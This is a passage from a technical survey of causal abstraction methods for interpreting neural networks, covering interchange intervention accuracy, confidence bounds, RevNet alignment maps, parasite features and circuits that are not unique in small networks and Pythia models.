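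Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures the share of swaps that succeed, not the share of inputs on which the network follows the algorithm. Suppose researchers swap activations between all ordered pairs of 1,000 examples and 81% of the swaps succeed. Every failure might involve at least one of the same 100 examples. The abstraction would then hold perfectly among the other 900, whose 900 × 900 swaps make up exactly 81% of the million. But if the failures were scattered at random, the largest subset without a failure would contain only about 20 examples. People could rely on the algorithm for most inputs in the first case, once they knew which ones, but could hardly rely on it for any in the second. IIA alone cannot distinguish the two cases, but finding the largest subset without a failure, as the BERT study did, would, and so would later methods that split the inputs by where an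 abstraction holds.

Researchers also have to compare a score with chance, which is 50% in the matching task. The score covers only the inputs they include. Both the BERT study and the benchmark left out examples the network got wrong, so even a perfect score would not show that the causal model explains the network's mistakes, which are often what people most want explained.

### Statistical guarantees

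An IIA from a few thousand swaps is an estimate, and published scores often come without a margin of error. Asiaee treats IIA as the average of a score over two distributions that researchers have to state in advance, one for the inputs and one for the interventions. If they also fix the number of swaps $n$ in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the estimate is within

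$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true average. For 5,000 swaps and 95% confidence, this is 1.9 percentage points.

In practice, people look at the results as they come in and may stop when the score looks good, which makes this margin too narrow. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each swap. With the stated probability, all of them contain the true value, so the sequence stays valid however often people look and whenever they stop. The simplest version widens the margin for 5,000 swaps to 4.6 points.

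Asiaee also uses a more efficient version based on betting. For each candidate value $m$ of the true average, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on whether the next score $B_t$ will be above or below $m$. After $n$ swaps, the gambler has

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda_t (B_t - m)\big),$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the size and direction of each bet, chosen from earlier results only. If $m$ is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever turning one unit into 20 is at most 5%. Researchers can therefore rule out any $m$ for which the gambler gets that far. This takes fewer swaps when the scores vary little, as they do when nearly every swap succeeds.

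Asiaee tested the method on a network that recognises handwritten digits with over 98% accuracy. The high-level models were smaller versions of the network that kept 64, 128 or 256 of the 512 units in its second hidden layer. In each trial, every retained unit had a set chance of receiving its activation from another image. When that chance was one half, the most faithful smaller network agreed with the original in 68.9% of trials, and none could be certified as at least 90% faithful. When the chance was one tenth, the same smaller network agreed in 99.0% of trials. The betting method then needed 64 trials to certify that it was at least 90% faithful, while the simpler method needed 1,141.

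The two scores differ by 30 points although neither the network nor the proposed abstraction changed, so anyone who reports that an abstraction is 99% faithful also has to say which interventions they used. The choice of interventions also affects comparisons between ways of measuring disagreement. With half the units swapped, changing the measure lowered one estimate from 67% to 58%, but with milder swaps it made no detectable difference.

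Researchers can also concentrate on interventions that are likely to fail, as long as they give those trials less weight in the average. This helps find counterexamples, but it roughly doubled the number of swaps needed to certify the most faithful network. If researchers test many alignments and report the best one, they have to correct for that selection, for example by dividing the permitted error $\delta$ by the number of alignments. The BERT study involved such selection over locations, and DAS involved it over repeated runs.

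None of this shows that the abstraction is right. Asiaee distinguishes estimating a causal quantity from showing that it is the right one, and gives guarantees only for the estimate.

### Testing the metrics themselves

It is hard to tell whether IIA detects wrong explanations of a trained network, because nobody has the right explanation to compare them with. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, therefore used ten systems with known high-level explanations. One is a gas of simulated particles, which the gas laws describe at a higher level. Others include predators and prey, a gene network, a 1970s microprocessor, and a transformer whose weights come from a program that sorts numbers. For each system, they wrote a correct explanation and altered it in various ways to make it wrong, then tested whether more than thirty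 metrics could distinguish the correct explanation from the wrong ones.

Metrics that only compare ordinary outputs often missed the broken explanations, and metrics based on causal abstraction did best overall. Méloux and colleagues then built six harder cases, in which the broken explanation either predicts the same ordinary outputs as the correct one or fails only under particular interventions. IIA detected the broken explanation in only two of the six cases.

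Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can miss a faulty explanation, partly because it measures only the final output. The explanation can therefore be wrong about the variables in between. IIA also doesn't test variables that the explanation omits. In one of the cases that IIA missed, the explanation leaves out a hidden variable that affects both the input and the output.

Méloux and colleagues propose a metric called Causal Abstraction Error (CAE), which detected all six. It turns the equation for an exact transformation into a measured distance $D$, averaged over many interventions $I$:

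$$\mathrm{CAE} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[D\big(\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(M_I)),\ \mathrm{Solve}(M^*_{\omega(I)})\big)\Big].$$

The comparison can include intermediate variables, and an intervention can set several variables at once. Some interventions also randomize the variables left out of the explanation, which should make no difference if the explanation correctly omits them. Without these interventions, CAE missed two of the six cases.

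That last test is stricter than constructive abstraction. The alignment for the hand-built network puts $v_1$ to $v_4$ in the leftover cell, although they carry the result of the comparison to the output. Random values in $v_1$ can change the network's answer, so the correct algorithm would fail the test. Researchers can exempt such units by declaring them internal to the explanation, but then they have to decide which units to exempt. The benchmark provides little evidence about this, because only two of its ten systems have any leftover variables to test.

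About 30 interventions were enough to detect most of the broken explanations, but rare errors take more. In the sorting transformer, the broken explanation was wrong only when the first number was the smallest. This happened less often in longer lists, and the number of interventions needed rose in proportion. By the same reasoning, if an explanation fails in one trial out of 1,000, it would take about 3,000 random trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

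No system in the benchmark learned from data, and even the transformer's weights came from a compiler. In a trained network, researchers also have to find the alignment, whereas Méloux and colleagues wrote theirs by hand. They acknowledge that CAE takes the alignment as given, so a sufficiently contrived alignment could still pass.

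## Can the test pass when the abstraction is wrong?

A network can pass the interchange intervention test perfectly without following the proposed algorithm, because the alignment map itself can perform the algorithm's computation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if researchers can use any one-to-one alignment map, nearly every network passes the test for every algorithm that solves its task. False passes also occur with much simpler maps.

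### Any algorithm fits any network

Distributed alignment search (DAS) rotates a layer's activations, swaps some of the rotated coordinates between two inputs, and rotates back. The theorem replaces the rotation with any invertible function $\phi$ that turns the activations into an equally long list of coordinates. It makes five assumptions:

1. Someone could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images.
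2. No layer has the same activations for two different inputs.
3. In every layer, for each possible output, some setting of the activations makes the network give that output.
4. The network is large enough for each of the algorithm's variables to have its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

If all five hold, there is a $\phi$ for which every interchange intervention gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

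The hand-built network for the matching task breaks the second assumption, because some different inputs produce the same activations. But networks whose weights weren't chosen by hand seem to lose much less information. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights almost surely meet the assumption, if we ignore rounding. They also ran small trained networks on 1.28 million inputs and found no two inputs that produced the same activations.

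The proof builds $\phi$ point by point. Suppose we want to place an algorithm's only intermediate variable, $B$, in a certain layer. Ordinary inputs produce only countably many activation patterns, and there are uncountably many real numbers, so we can give each pattern a list of coordinates in which each coordinate alone identifies the pattern, and therefore the input. We assign one of these coordinates to $B$. Because it identifies the input, it determines the value of $B$, whatever function of the input $B$ computes.

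Now we swap that coordinate from a source $s$ into a base $b$. The new list has the source's code in one place and the base's code everywhere else. No input produces this mixture, so we are still free to decide which activations $\phi^{-1}$ turns it into. The two codes tell us which inputs we started with, so we can run the algorithm to find its answer after the swap, $H_{s\to b}$. We then choose activations $h^*$ that make the network $N$ give the same answer:

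$$\phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{code}(s), \mathrm{code}(b)\big) = h^*, \qquad N(h^*) = H_{s\to b}.$$

The third assumption is that such activations exist. Small changes to them don't change the answer, so there are uncountably many, enough to assign a different one to every mixture.

The network contributes only different activations for different inputs and some way to produce each output. The algorithm is in $\phi$, which works like an enormous lookup table. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't show where a network represents each high-level variable. An alignment is meant to show this, but this one cannot, because every coordinate identifies the whole input.

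The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that a map fitted to some inputs would work on others. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as an extreme form of overfitting.

The proof needs the fifth assumption only for inputs without a swap. A swap between two different inputs always creates a mixture, and the map determines what happens to mixtures. A network that cannot do the task at all could therefore still have perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

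### What happened when researchers tried to learn the maps

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the activations as they are, so it can only assign whole units to variables. Orthogonal maps are the rotations and reflections that DAS uses. The most flexible maps were reversible residual networks, or RevNets. A RevNet layer splits the activations into two halves, $a$ and $b$, and adds to each half a function of the other:

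$$a' = a + F(b), \qquad b' = b + G(a').$$

Here $F$ and $G$ are small neural networks. However complicated they are, we can undo the layer by subtracting $G(a')$ from $b'$ to get $b$, and then subtracting $F(b)$ from $a'$ to get $a$.

The first experiments used the matching task and the three algorithms from the original DAS study. The networks had three hidden layers of 16 units and were more than 99% accurate. For the two algorithms that compute equality relations, orthogonal maps had much lower IIA in the third layer than in earlier ones, as in the DAS study. RevNets had near-perfect IIA in all three layers. The conclusion suggested by the low scores, that the network no longer kept the relations separate by the third layer, therefore depends on the kind of map.

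RevNets also reached an IIA of over 80% in the first layer of networks with random weights. These networks had learned nothing, so they could not have been following the algorithm. As training went on, simpler maps gradually reached high scores too.

Another experiment used networks whose algorithm was known in advance. The task has three pairs of objects. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ say whether the objects in the left, middle and right pairs are equal, the correct answer is

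$$(a \text{ and } b) \text{ or } (b \text{ and } c) \;=\; b \text{ and } (a \text{ or } c).$$

The left and right sides describe different algorithms, which always give the same answer but have different intermediate variables. Sutter and colleagues trained some networks so that interventions on chosen units in the second layer had the effects one algorithm predicts, then tested for both algorithms. The table gives the approximate IIA in that layer, in per cent.

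| Algorithm used in training | Algorithm tested | Orthogonal map | RevNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ($a$ and $b$) or ($b$ and $c$) | same | 100 | 100 |
| ($a$ and $b$) or ($b$ and $c$) | other | 75 | almost 100 |
| $b$ and ($a$ or $c$) | same | 100 | 100 |
| $b$ and ($a$ or $c$) | other | 65 | 100 |

With orthogonal maps, the test identified the algorithm from training. With RevNets, it could hardly distinguish the two.

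The same thing happened with Pythia, a family of language models. The task was to identify an indirect object. A text introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the other name. Of the four model sizes, only the two largest, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet RevNets aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of all four sizes. The largest model started to get the task right only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer RevNet achieved near-perfect IIA on it at every stage, including before the model was trained.

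### The algorithm that stayed near 50%

For the algorithm that stores only the first object's identity, IIA stayed near chance (50%) with all three kinds of map, although by the theorem a perfect map should exist.

Sutter and colleagues think that their RevNets were too small to represent that map. When they trained a RevNet on only 1,000 swaps, it got more than 99% of them right. When they trained it on 1.28 million, it got no more than 55% right, even on the training data. The activations seemed to contain the information about the first object, since no two inputs had the same activations, but that information was hard to separate. In the third layer, the closest activations for inputs with the same two equality relations were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for inputs whose relations differed. A map has to magnify those tiny differences to swap the first object's identity.

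Geiger and colleagues, in their paper on computational explanation, take these experiments to show that suitable maps are hard to find, even with reversible networks (RevNets). That is true for this algorithm, but suitable maps were found with little difficulty using RevNets for the other two algorithms and for the language models.

If the explanation is right, the result of the test depends on the size of the RevNet. We then can't tell from the score alone whether the algorithm is right, since a map that is too simple may lower the score and one that is too powerful may raise it.

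### Should alignment maps be linear?

One response is to allow only linear maps, such as the rotations in DAS. In the largest Pythia model, the linear map's IIA rose roughly as the model learned the task, and it approached 100% only at the end of training. This seems much closer to what a test should do. But the linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's score on the task, so the map may have learned part of the task too.

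Restricting maps in this way assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which says that networks store information in linear subspaces of their activations. Small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols are among the known exceptions. Some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which is a less clear exception because the circle lies in a plane that a rotation can still isolate. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model in which a non-linear representation plays the role of a high-level variable.

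The hypothesis may therefore be right for most variables, but researchers can't assume in advance that it holds for a particular one. If they use linear maps, they might miss a variable that the network uses, while unrestricted maps will find variables that it doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to decide how much added complexity a higher score justifies. They recommend linear maps when researchers have reason to think the variables they are looking for are linear.

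Researchers had a similar argument about probes. A powerful probe can itself learn to compute the variable, so its success may reveal little about the network. Some researchers proposed measuring how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels and taking this into account. Others proposed reporting accuracy alongside the probe's complexity, or preferring probes with short descriptions. None of these proposals settled the argument. Causal abstraction can have the same problem, even though it tests whether the variable influences the output, because a powerful alignment map can create that influence as well as the variable.

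### Does the map work on new inputs?

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and still defend causal abstraction. They compare the theorem to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a naive definition of implementation, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. David Chalmers replied that the causal relations among the system's parts must also match those in the computation. The theorem shows that this condition is not enough if people can divide the system into parts however they like.

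Geiger and colleagues give the same answer as for the circuit that never stores $B_2$. In a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm for its task, and an interventionist account of causation requires nothing more, but not every such implementation explains much. People usually want to know what a system will do with inputs they haven't tried, or after more training. Suppose a child can match pairs of shapes with pairs of faces. If she does this by comparing the two relations, we can predict that she will also succeed with arrows pointing up or down, as long as she can tell them apart. If all we have is an arbitrary map fitted to shapes and faces, we can't predict how she will do with arrows.

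They also cite evidence that ordinary abstractions help with prediction. Huang and others used linear maps to locate variables in language models, then used those variables to predict whether the models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

One of the Pythia experiments supports this reply. In the main experiments, the same names could appear in training and test sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in the test sentences, they could no longer align the algorithm with the untrained model. With the trained model, RevNets still reached perfect IIA and linear maps did reasonably well.

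But testing on new inputs may not always be enough. In the matching task, each object is a list of random numbers, so nearly every test object was new to the map, and IIA still exceeded 80% in untrained networks. A test of generalisation probably has to use inputs of a different kind, and researchers have to decide which differences matter.

### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda (2024) described how the test can mislead even with a single direction and no complicated map. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains that this illusion combines two directions in a layer: one that separates the inputs but doesn't affect the output, and a dormant one, which affects the output but doesn't vary with the input. A swap along a direction between the two can change the output as predicted.

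For example, suppose a network's input $x$ is 1 or −1, and it has three hidden values and one output:

$$a = x, \qquad c = x, \qquad d = 0, \qquad y = a + 2d.$$

The network's output depends only on $a$, because $c$ has no effect on it and $d$ is always zero. Take the base $x = -1$, with hidden values (−1, −1, 0), and the source $x = 1$, with hidden values (1, 1, 0). If we swap along the direction halfway between $c$ and $d$, the base's values become (−1, 0, 1), and the output is −1 + 2 = 1, the same as the source's. The swap also works with the base and source reversed. IIA is therefore 100%, and the direction appears to carry $x$ to the output, although $a$ hasn't changed.

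Makelov and his co-authors called such results unfaithful because they depend on directions that the rest of the network ignores. Wu, Geiger and their co-authors replied that a genuine representation can lie partly in ignored directions. In the example, we could instead swap along the direction halfway between $a$ and $c$. This changes the base's values to (1, 1, 0), which match the source's. The swap is not misleading, even though the network ignores $c$.

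This reply seems right that an ignored component alone does not show that a result is an illusion. The earlier swap is suspicious because it sets $d$ to 1, although no input ever moves $d$ from zero. Wu and his co-authors also disputed how often such cases arise in practice.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* extends the problem to directions that the network does use. Its first example is a language model that chooses "is" for singular subjects and "are" for plural ones. Suppose a hidden value $n$ is −0.5 for singular subjects and 0.5 for plural ones, and the model chooses "are" when $n$ is positive. We add a unit $g$ that is −1 if the subject is masculine and 1 if it is feminine, and connect it to nothing.

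A sentence about a man has $g = -1$ and $n = -0.5$, and one about a woman has $g = 1$ and $n = -0.5$. Suppose we take the component along the direction halfway between $g$ and $n$ from the woman's sentence and swap it into the man's. The man's sentence then has $g = 0$ and $n = 0.5$, and the model continues "The man next to the counter" with "are". The swap makes it look as if the subject's gender controls the verb, although $g$ has no effect on anything.

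Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It links a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. They proved that an invertible linear map can create such a link whenever the inputs form two groups that are tight enough and far enough apart along the first direction, and the second direction steers the output strongly enough. They also proved a version for rotations, under stricter conditions.

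The experiments used a rotation followed by a linear map on only two of the rotated coordinates. This slightly more flexible map made gender appear to control the verb in a Pythia model with a billion parameters. In Llama-3.1, it also found a direction that seemed to represent the carry in two-digit addition, which DAS had mostly failed to find. Swapping in the carry from another sum then usually changed the answer as predicted.

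Moving activations to different points in the two-coordinate plane tested whether the model used this direction. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed by 10 when activations moved along the other, perpendicular diagonal. By contrast, for a feature the model does use, whether the subject is singular or plural, each group of inputs was already in the region that produces its own output.

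Removing the two coordinates lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random directions left it at 99.1% on average. The drop is larger than the typical variation among the random trials, so the coordinates may play some minor part. Language models can also compensate for missing parts, which makes this kind of test less conclusive. Neither DAS nor the new map would find a carry that Llama-3.1 stored non-linearly.

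These results weaken the case for linear maps as a safeguard. A limit on how much a map can stretch the activations might help, because the proof for linear maps works by turning the difference between the two groups towards the steering direction and then stretching it until it changes the output. Sun and Toneva include such a limit in their definition of a representation, which allows only linear maps that never lengthen a vector. But this limit would not prevent every parasite feature, because it still allows rotations.

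### Activations that no input produces

The mixtures in the theorem and the value $d = 1$ in the subspace illusion are both off-distribution states. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that many common kinds of intervention produce such states. They distinguish harmless divergence, which doesn't affect how the network reaches its output, from pernicious divergence, which can activate a hidden pathway that gives the predicted output by a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. Pernicious divergence can also cause dormant changes in behaviour, which a test on the original task may miss.

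Their remedy adds a term to the training loss that keeps activations after an intervention closer to natural ones. This should make pernicious divergence less likely, but distance from natural activations is a poor measure of harm. In the network with $y = a + 2d$, setting $c$ to 100 moves the activations very far without changing the answer, while setting $d$ to 1 moves them only slightly but changes the answer.

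*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that Grant and colleagues left open how to tell the harmful cases from the harmless ones. It adds that telling them apart is hard partly because nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason.

Parasite features make it harder still, because the steering direction may take an ordinary value. In the verb example, the swap sets $n$ to 0.5, as a plural subject would. The only unusual value is $g = 0$, which has no effect on the model's output. A check for unusual activations would therefore flag $g$ and miss the change in $n$ that alters the verb.

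## Can several causal models fit the same network equally well?

Several causal models can fit the same network equally well, even when no alignment map performs the algorithm's computation itself. Each model meets the stated criteria, so the criteria give no reason to prefer one of them. Statisticians would say that the explanation is not identifiable, meaning that the evidence and assumptions don't single out one answer. This differs from a false pass, in which a test accepts a model that is wrong about the network.

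### Searching a small network completely

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could check every candidate explanation. Their main example was exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched in two ways. In "where-then-what", they first looked for a circuit, here a part of the network that still gives the right outputs when the rest is switched off, and then worked out what each unit in it does. In "what-then-where", they started with an algorithm and looked for places in the network that could represent its variables, as distributed alignment search (DAS) does.

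For XOR, the where-then-what approach yielded 85 circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or more than 45,000 explanations in total. The what-then-where approach yielded 159 ways to map an algorithm onto the network. More than one algorithm fitted the network, and the same algorithm could fit in different places.

A network with four hidden units shows how this can happen. Its inputs $A$ and $B$ are 0 or 1, and it answers yes if $y$ is above 0.5:

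$$h_1 = \sigma(A - B),\quad h_2 = \sigma(B - A),\quad h_3 = \sigma(A + B),\quad h_4 = \sigma(A + B - 1),$$

$$y = h_1 + h_2 + h_3 - 2h_4.$$

The network contains two circuits that can each compute XOR alone. If we switch off $h_3$ and $h_4$, then $h_1$ and $h_2$ compute it by checking whether either input is on without the other. If we switch off $h_1$ and $h_2$ instead, $h_3$ and $h_4$ compute it by counting the inputs that are on and cancelling the count when both are.

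The circuit of $h_1$ and $h_2$ also has several interpretations. Each unit's active state can stand for 1 or 0, so there are four ways to label the two units. The output could be "$h_1$ or $h_2$" or "exactly one of $h_1$ and $h_2$", because no input activates both. This gives eight interpretations in total. An interchange intervention can rule out half of them. If we copy $h_1$ from the input 1, 0 into a run on 0, 1, both units are active and the circuit outputs yes, so the output is "$h_1$ or $h_2$". The remaining four differ only in their labels, and most people would call them the same explanation. The number of explanations therefore depends on which differences we count.

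A circuit can also meet one of the two criteria and fail the other. Suppose all four units are on, the input is 1, 0, and we set $h_1$ to 0. An account that includes only $h_1$ and $h_2$ predicts no, but the network still outputs yes because of $h_3$. The account therefore passes only when the rest of the network is off.

Each connection added to a network doubles the number of possible circuits, so nobody can check every circuit in a large network. Requiring one circuit to reproduce several tasks can shorten the list of candidates for a given network but never lengthen it, because that circuit must also work for each task separately. Stricter tests also help, but they may not be enough. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a post in an online series on the same problem, reports that counterfactual tests narrowed the candidates further than observation or intervention alone, but did not settle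 which connections belonged to the circuit.

### Many circuits in language models

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found the same variety in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy from earlier in a sequence, so that after "A B C D", some other items and then "A B C", they should predict "D". Makou and colleagues drew the items from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control. They searched for a circuit three times in each condition for each model, which gave 75 circuits. Their search algorithm removes connections that have little effect on the output.

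The circuits for different bands had different connections, and those for rare items were larger, but these differences do not show that the models copy rare and common items by different mechanisms. Connections found only in one band's circuit also helped with the other bands, and in every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Activations could also be swapped between bands, and even repeated searches within one band gave different circuits.

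Makou and colleagues suggest that this happens because a network has redundant routes. In the XOR network, we can remove $h_1$ or $h_3$ without changing any answer, but removing both makes the network wrong on the input (1, 0). An algorithm that removes one part at a time has to keep one of them, and a small difference in the data can determine which. Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small networks to use two separate rules, which the tests distinguished. The tests could still have missed differences between word positions or between features inside a component.

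The usual way of scoring circuits can hide the variety among them. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, not just those the search chose. Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined how much of a group of neurons is needed to change a network's answer. The network answered two-step questions, such as one that requires finding the country of the Eiffel Tower and then that country's capital. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone, which could change the answer from "Paris" to "France". Yavuz tested all 4,096 possible subsets of the 12 neurons.

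Across three language models, the full group of neurons made the model prefer the first-step answer in 28 of 32 cases, while 12 random neurons never did. In 17 of those 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each had this effect alone. This was more common when the model had been less sure of its answer (13 of 15 cases, against 4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff for "less sure" after seeing some of the results.

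These subsets are not necessarily rival accounts of how the model finds the capital of France, because many different interventions may disrupt an answer that the model reaches in only one way. Activations copied from unrelated questions also weakened the correct answer considerably, so part of the effect was disruption.

### A model that credits the wrong input

*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes two accounts that cannot both be right. Its example is a model with five variables. $X_3$ copies $X_1$, $X_4$ copies $X_2$, and the output $X_5$ copies $X_3$, so the output depends on $X_1$ and not on $X_2$. But suppose we only consider inputs where $(X_1, X_2)$ is (0, 0) or (1, 1).

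The proposed high-level model is a chain in which $Y_2$ copies $Y_1$ and $Y_3$ copies $Y_2$. We align $Y_2$ with $X_3$ and $Y_3$ with $X_5$. $Y_1$ should be aligned with $X_1$, but the post aligns it with $X_2$. The table compares translating the low-level result with running the high-level model. Its last row is an input outside the permitted set.

| Input | Intervention | $X_1$ to $X_5$ | Translated | High-level model |
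|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | none | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0 | $X_3 = 1$ | 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | none | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | $X_3 = 0$ | 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | none | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The explanation that the output depends on $X_1$ and the explanation that it depends on $X_2$ both pass every check on the two permitted inputs. Also testing (1, 0) or (0, 1) shows which one is wrong.

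One reader commented that every finite set of inputs has this weakness. Given any abstraction that holds on the set, we can tag each input with a number and build a new low-level model that ignores the tags already used but gives different values for a new one. The abstraction then holds for all the old inputs and fails on the new one. The post's author agreed that some assumption about the inputs is always necessary, but said the main complaint was about mechanism, since $X_1$ produces the output and $X_2$ doesn't, even on the two permitted inputs. Another reader proposed adding the condition "$X_1 = X_2$" to the explanation. The author replied that this would correct its predictions without making it a good account of the mechanism.

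The puzzle seems to depend on a ban on changing $X_2$ alone. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are separate variables, constructive abstraction normally lets us set $X_2$ to 1 while $X_1$ stays at 0. The output then stays at 0, so the account that credits $X_2$ fails. The author suggests that readers who object to the restricted inputs could treat the pair as one variable. But a single variable with the values (0, 0) and (1, 1) has no separate part called $X_2$, and mapping it to its first number is the same as mapping it to its second. The abstraction then supports only the true claim that the pair's shared value determines the output, and the mistake is to read this as a claim about $X_2$.

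The puzzle still matters for anyone who tests an explanation only on a fixed dataset. If two features always occur together in that dataset, the test cannot show which one the network uses.

### Asking whether two networks share an interpretation

Sun and Toneva propose asking whether two networks share an interpretation, which doesn't require either network to have a unique one. They call this relation interpretive equivalence. An interpretation is a high-level causal model that abstracts a network, and its implementations are all the networks that it abstracts under the permitted alignments. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

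Exact equality is too strict for trained networks, so they measure how far apart the two sets of implementations $S_1$ and $S_2$ are:

$$d_{\text{interp}} = \max\Big(\sup_{F \in S_1}\inf_{G \in S_2} d(F, G),\ \ \sup_{G \in S_2}\inf_{F \in S_1} d(F, G)\Big).$$

Here $d(F, G)$ compares the internal values of two networks on the task. We find the distance from each network in either set to the nearest network in the other set, and $d_{\text{interp}}$ is the largest of these distances.

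Nobody can list all the implementations, so Sun and Toneva estimate the answer from samples. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't seem to matter for the task. They then check whether a variant's activations are closer to those of another variant of the same network than to those of the other network, where "closer" means that a linear map can predict one set of activations from the other more accurately. If the two networks share an interpretation, this should happen about half the time. With $s$ as the number of such results in $n$ rounds, each of which makes one comparison from each network's side, the score is

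$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

If variants are always closer to their own relatives, $s/n$ is 2 and congruity is 0. If they are closer in 70% of comparisons, $s/n$ is 1.4 and congruity is 0.6. At 50%, congruity is 1. This measure distinguished sorting from counting in their networks for checking lists.

They also measured congruity between language models that identify an indirect object. Earlier studies had found one circuit in Pythia models of all sizes and a different one in two sizes of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, which agrees with those studies. If this holds up, researchers could interpret a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply the result to one with 2.8 billion.

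The scores are harder to compare across tasks. Congruity between GPT-2's ordinary next-word prediction and its identification of parts of speech was 0.48, slightly above the average of 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms, even though the two language tasks surely have less in common than two ways of sorting a list. Both language tasks used the same network, which may have raised the score.

Sun and Toneva prove that similar activations imply similar interpretations only within limits. In simplified form, their bound is

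$$d_{\text{interp}} \le \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + d_{\text{repr}} + e,$$

where $d_{\text{repr}}$ is the difference between the networks' activations and $e$ collects several error terms. Each $\kappa$ is the largest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation. A very abstract interpretation has implementations that differ greatly, so $\kappa$ is large and the bound says little.

The method also requires a choice of level. If we may pick any level, two networks with the same outputs always share an interpretation, the one with only the input and the output. Nearly every network for a task also implements every algorithm for it if we may pick any alignment. Sun and Toneva therefore accept non-uniqueness as necessary for comparing interpretations. In practice, the level depends on which parts they change to make the variants, and redundancy can complicate that choice. In the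 XOR network, $h_1$ and $h_3$ seem unimportant when we test them separately, but a variant that removes both no longer solves the task.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

There is good reason to want a unique explanation when competing explanations lead to different actions. Suppose $X_1$ is an applicant's gender, $X_2$ is a harmless feature that always accompanies it in the data, and a lender wants to stop the network from using gender. If the lender accepts the explanation that attributes the network's decisions to $X_2$ and disconnects $X_2$, the network will go on using gender as before. Only one of the explanations can be right, and since both passed the test, there is reason to run another.

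The XOR network is a different case because it contains both circuits. Each account correctly describes part of the network, but neither describes all of it. If someone disabled $h_1$ and $h_2$ to stop the network from computing XOR, it could still do so. The remedy here is an account that includes both circuits.

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation of a network must be unique. Several explanations may serve equally well if people only need to predict and control the network, but if understanding requires a unique one, the field needs stricter criteria.

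*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) rejects the assumption that a network has one true decomposition into parts. Researchers often worry when a feature found by one sparse autoencoder splits into several narrower features in a larger one, but this is a problem only if exactly one of these descriptions can be correct. On the paper's pluralist view, we should judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, and different purposes may call for different decompositions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly hold that the best explanation depends on people's existing concepts and goals. Someone who wants to make a crude change to a model may need much less detail than someone who wants to guarantee its performance.

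Causal accounts of a network at different levels can be compatible. "The network sorts the list" and a step-by-step description of the sorting can both be true, and the second implies the first. But an account that predicts the wrong result for an intervention it is meant to cover is wrong, whatever its purpose. When two accounts predict different results for the same intervention, researchers can usually carry it out and see which is wrong. If the accounts agree about every intervention that people care about, the choice between them can depend on convenience.

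A less accurate causal model is sometimes more useful. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows the algorithm for the matching task except that it treats one pair of different objects as the same. A second high-level model could include this exception in its rule and match the network perfectly. With the original algorithm, we can say that the network gives the wrong answer because it misrepresents the pair. With the exact model, we can't, because the exception is part of what the network is described as computing. The exact model is better for predicting the next output, but correcting the network also requires the simpler model to identify what went wrong.

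## What goes wrong when the input has thousands of pixels?

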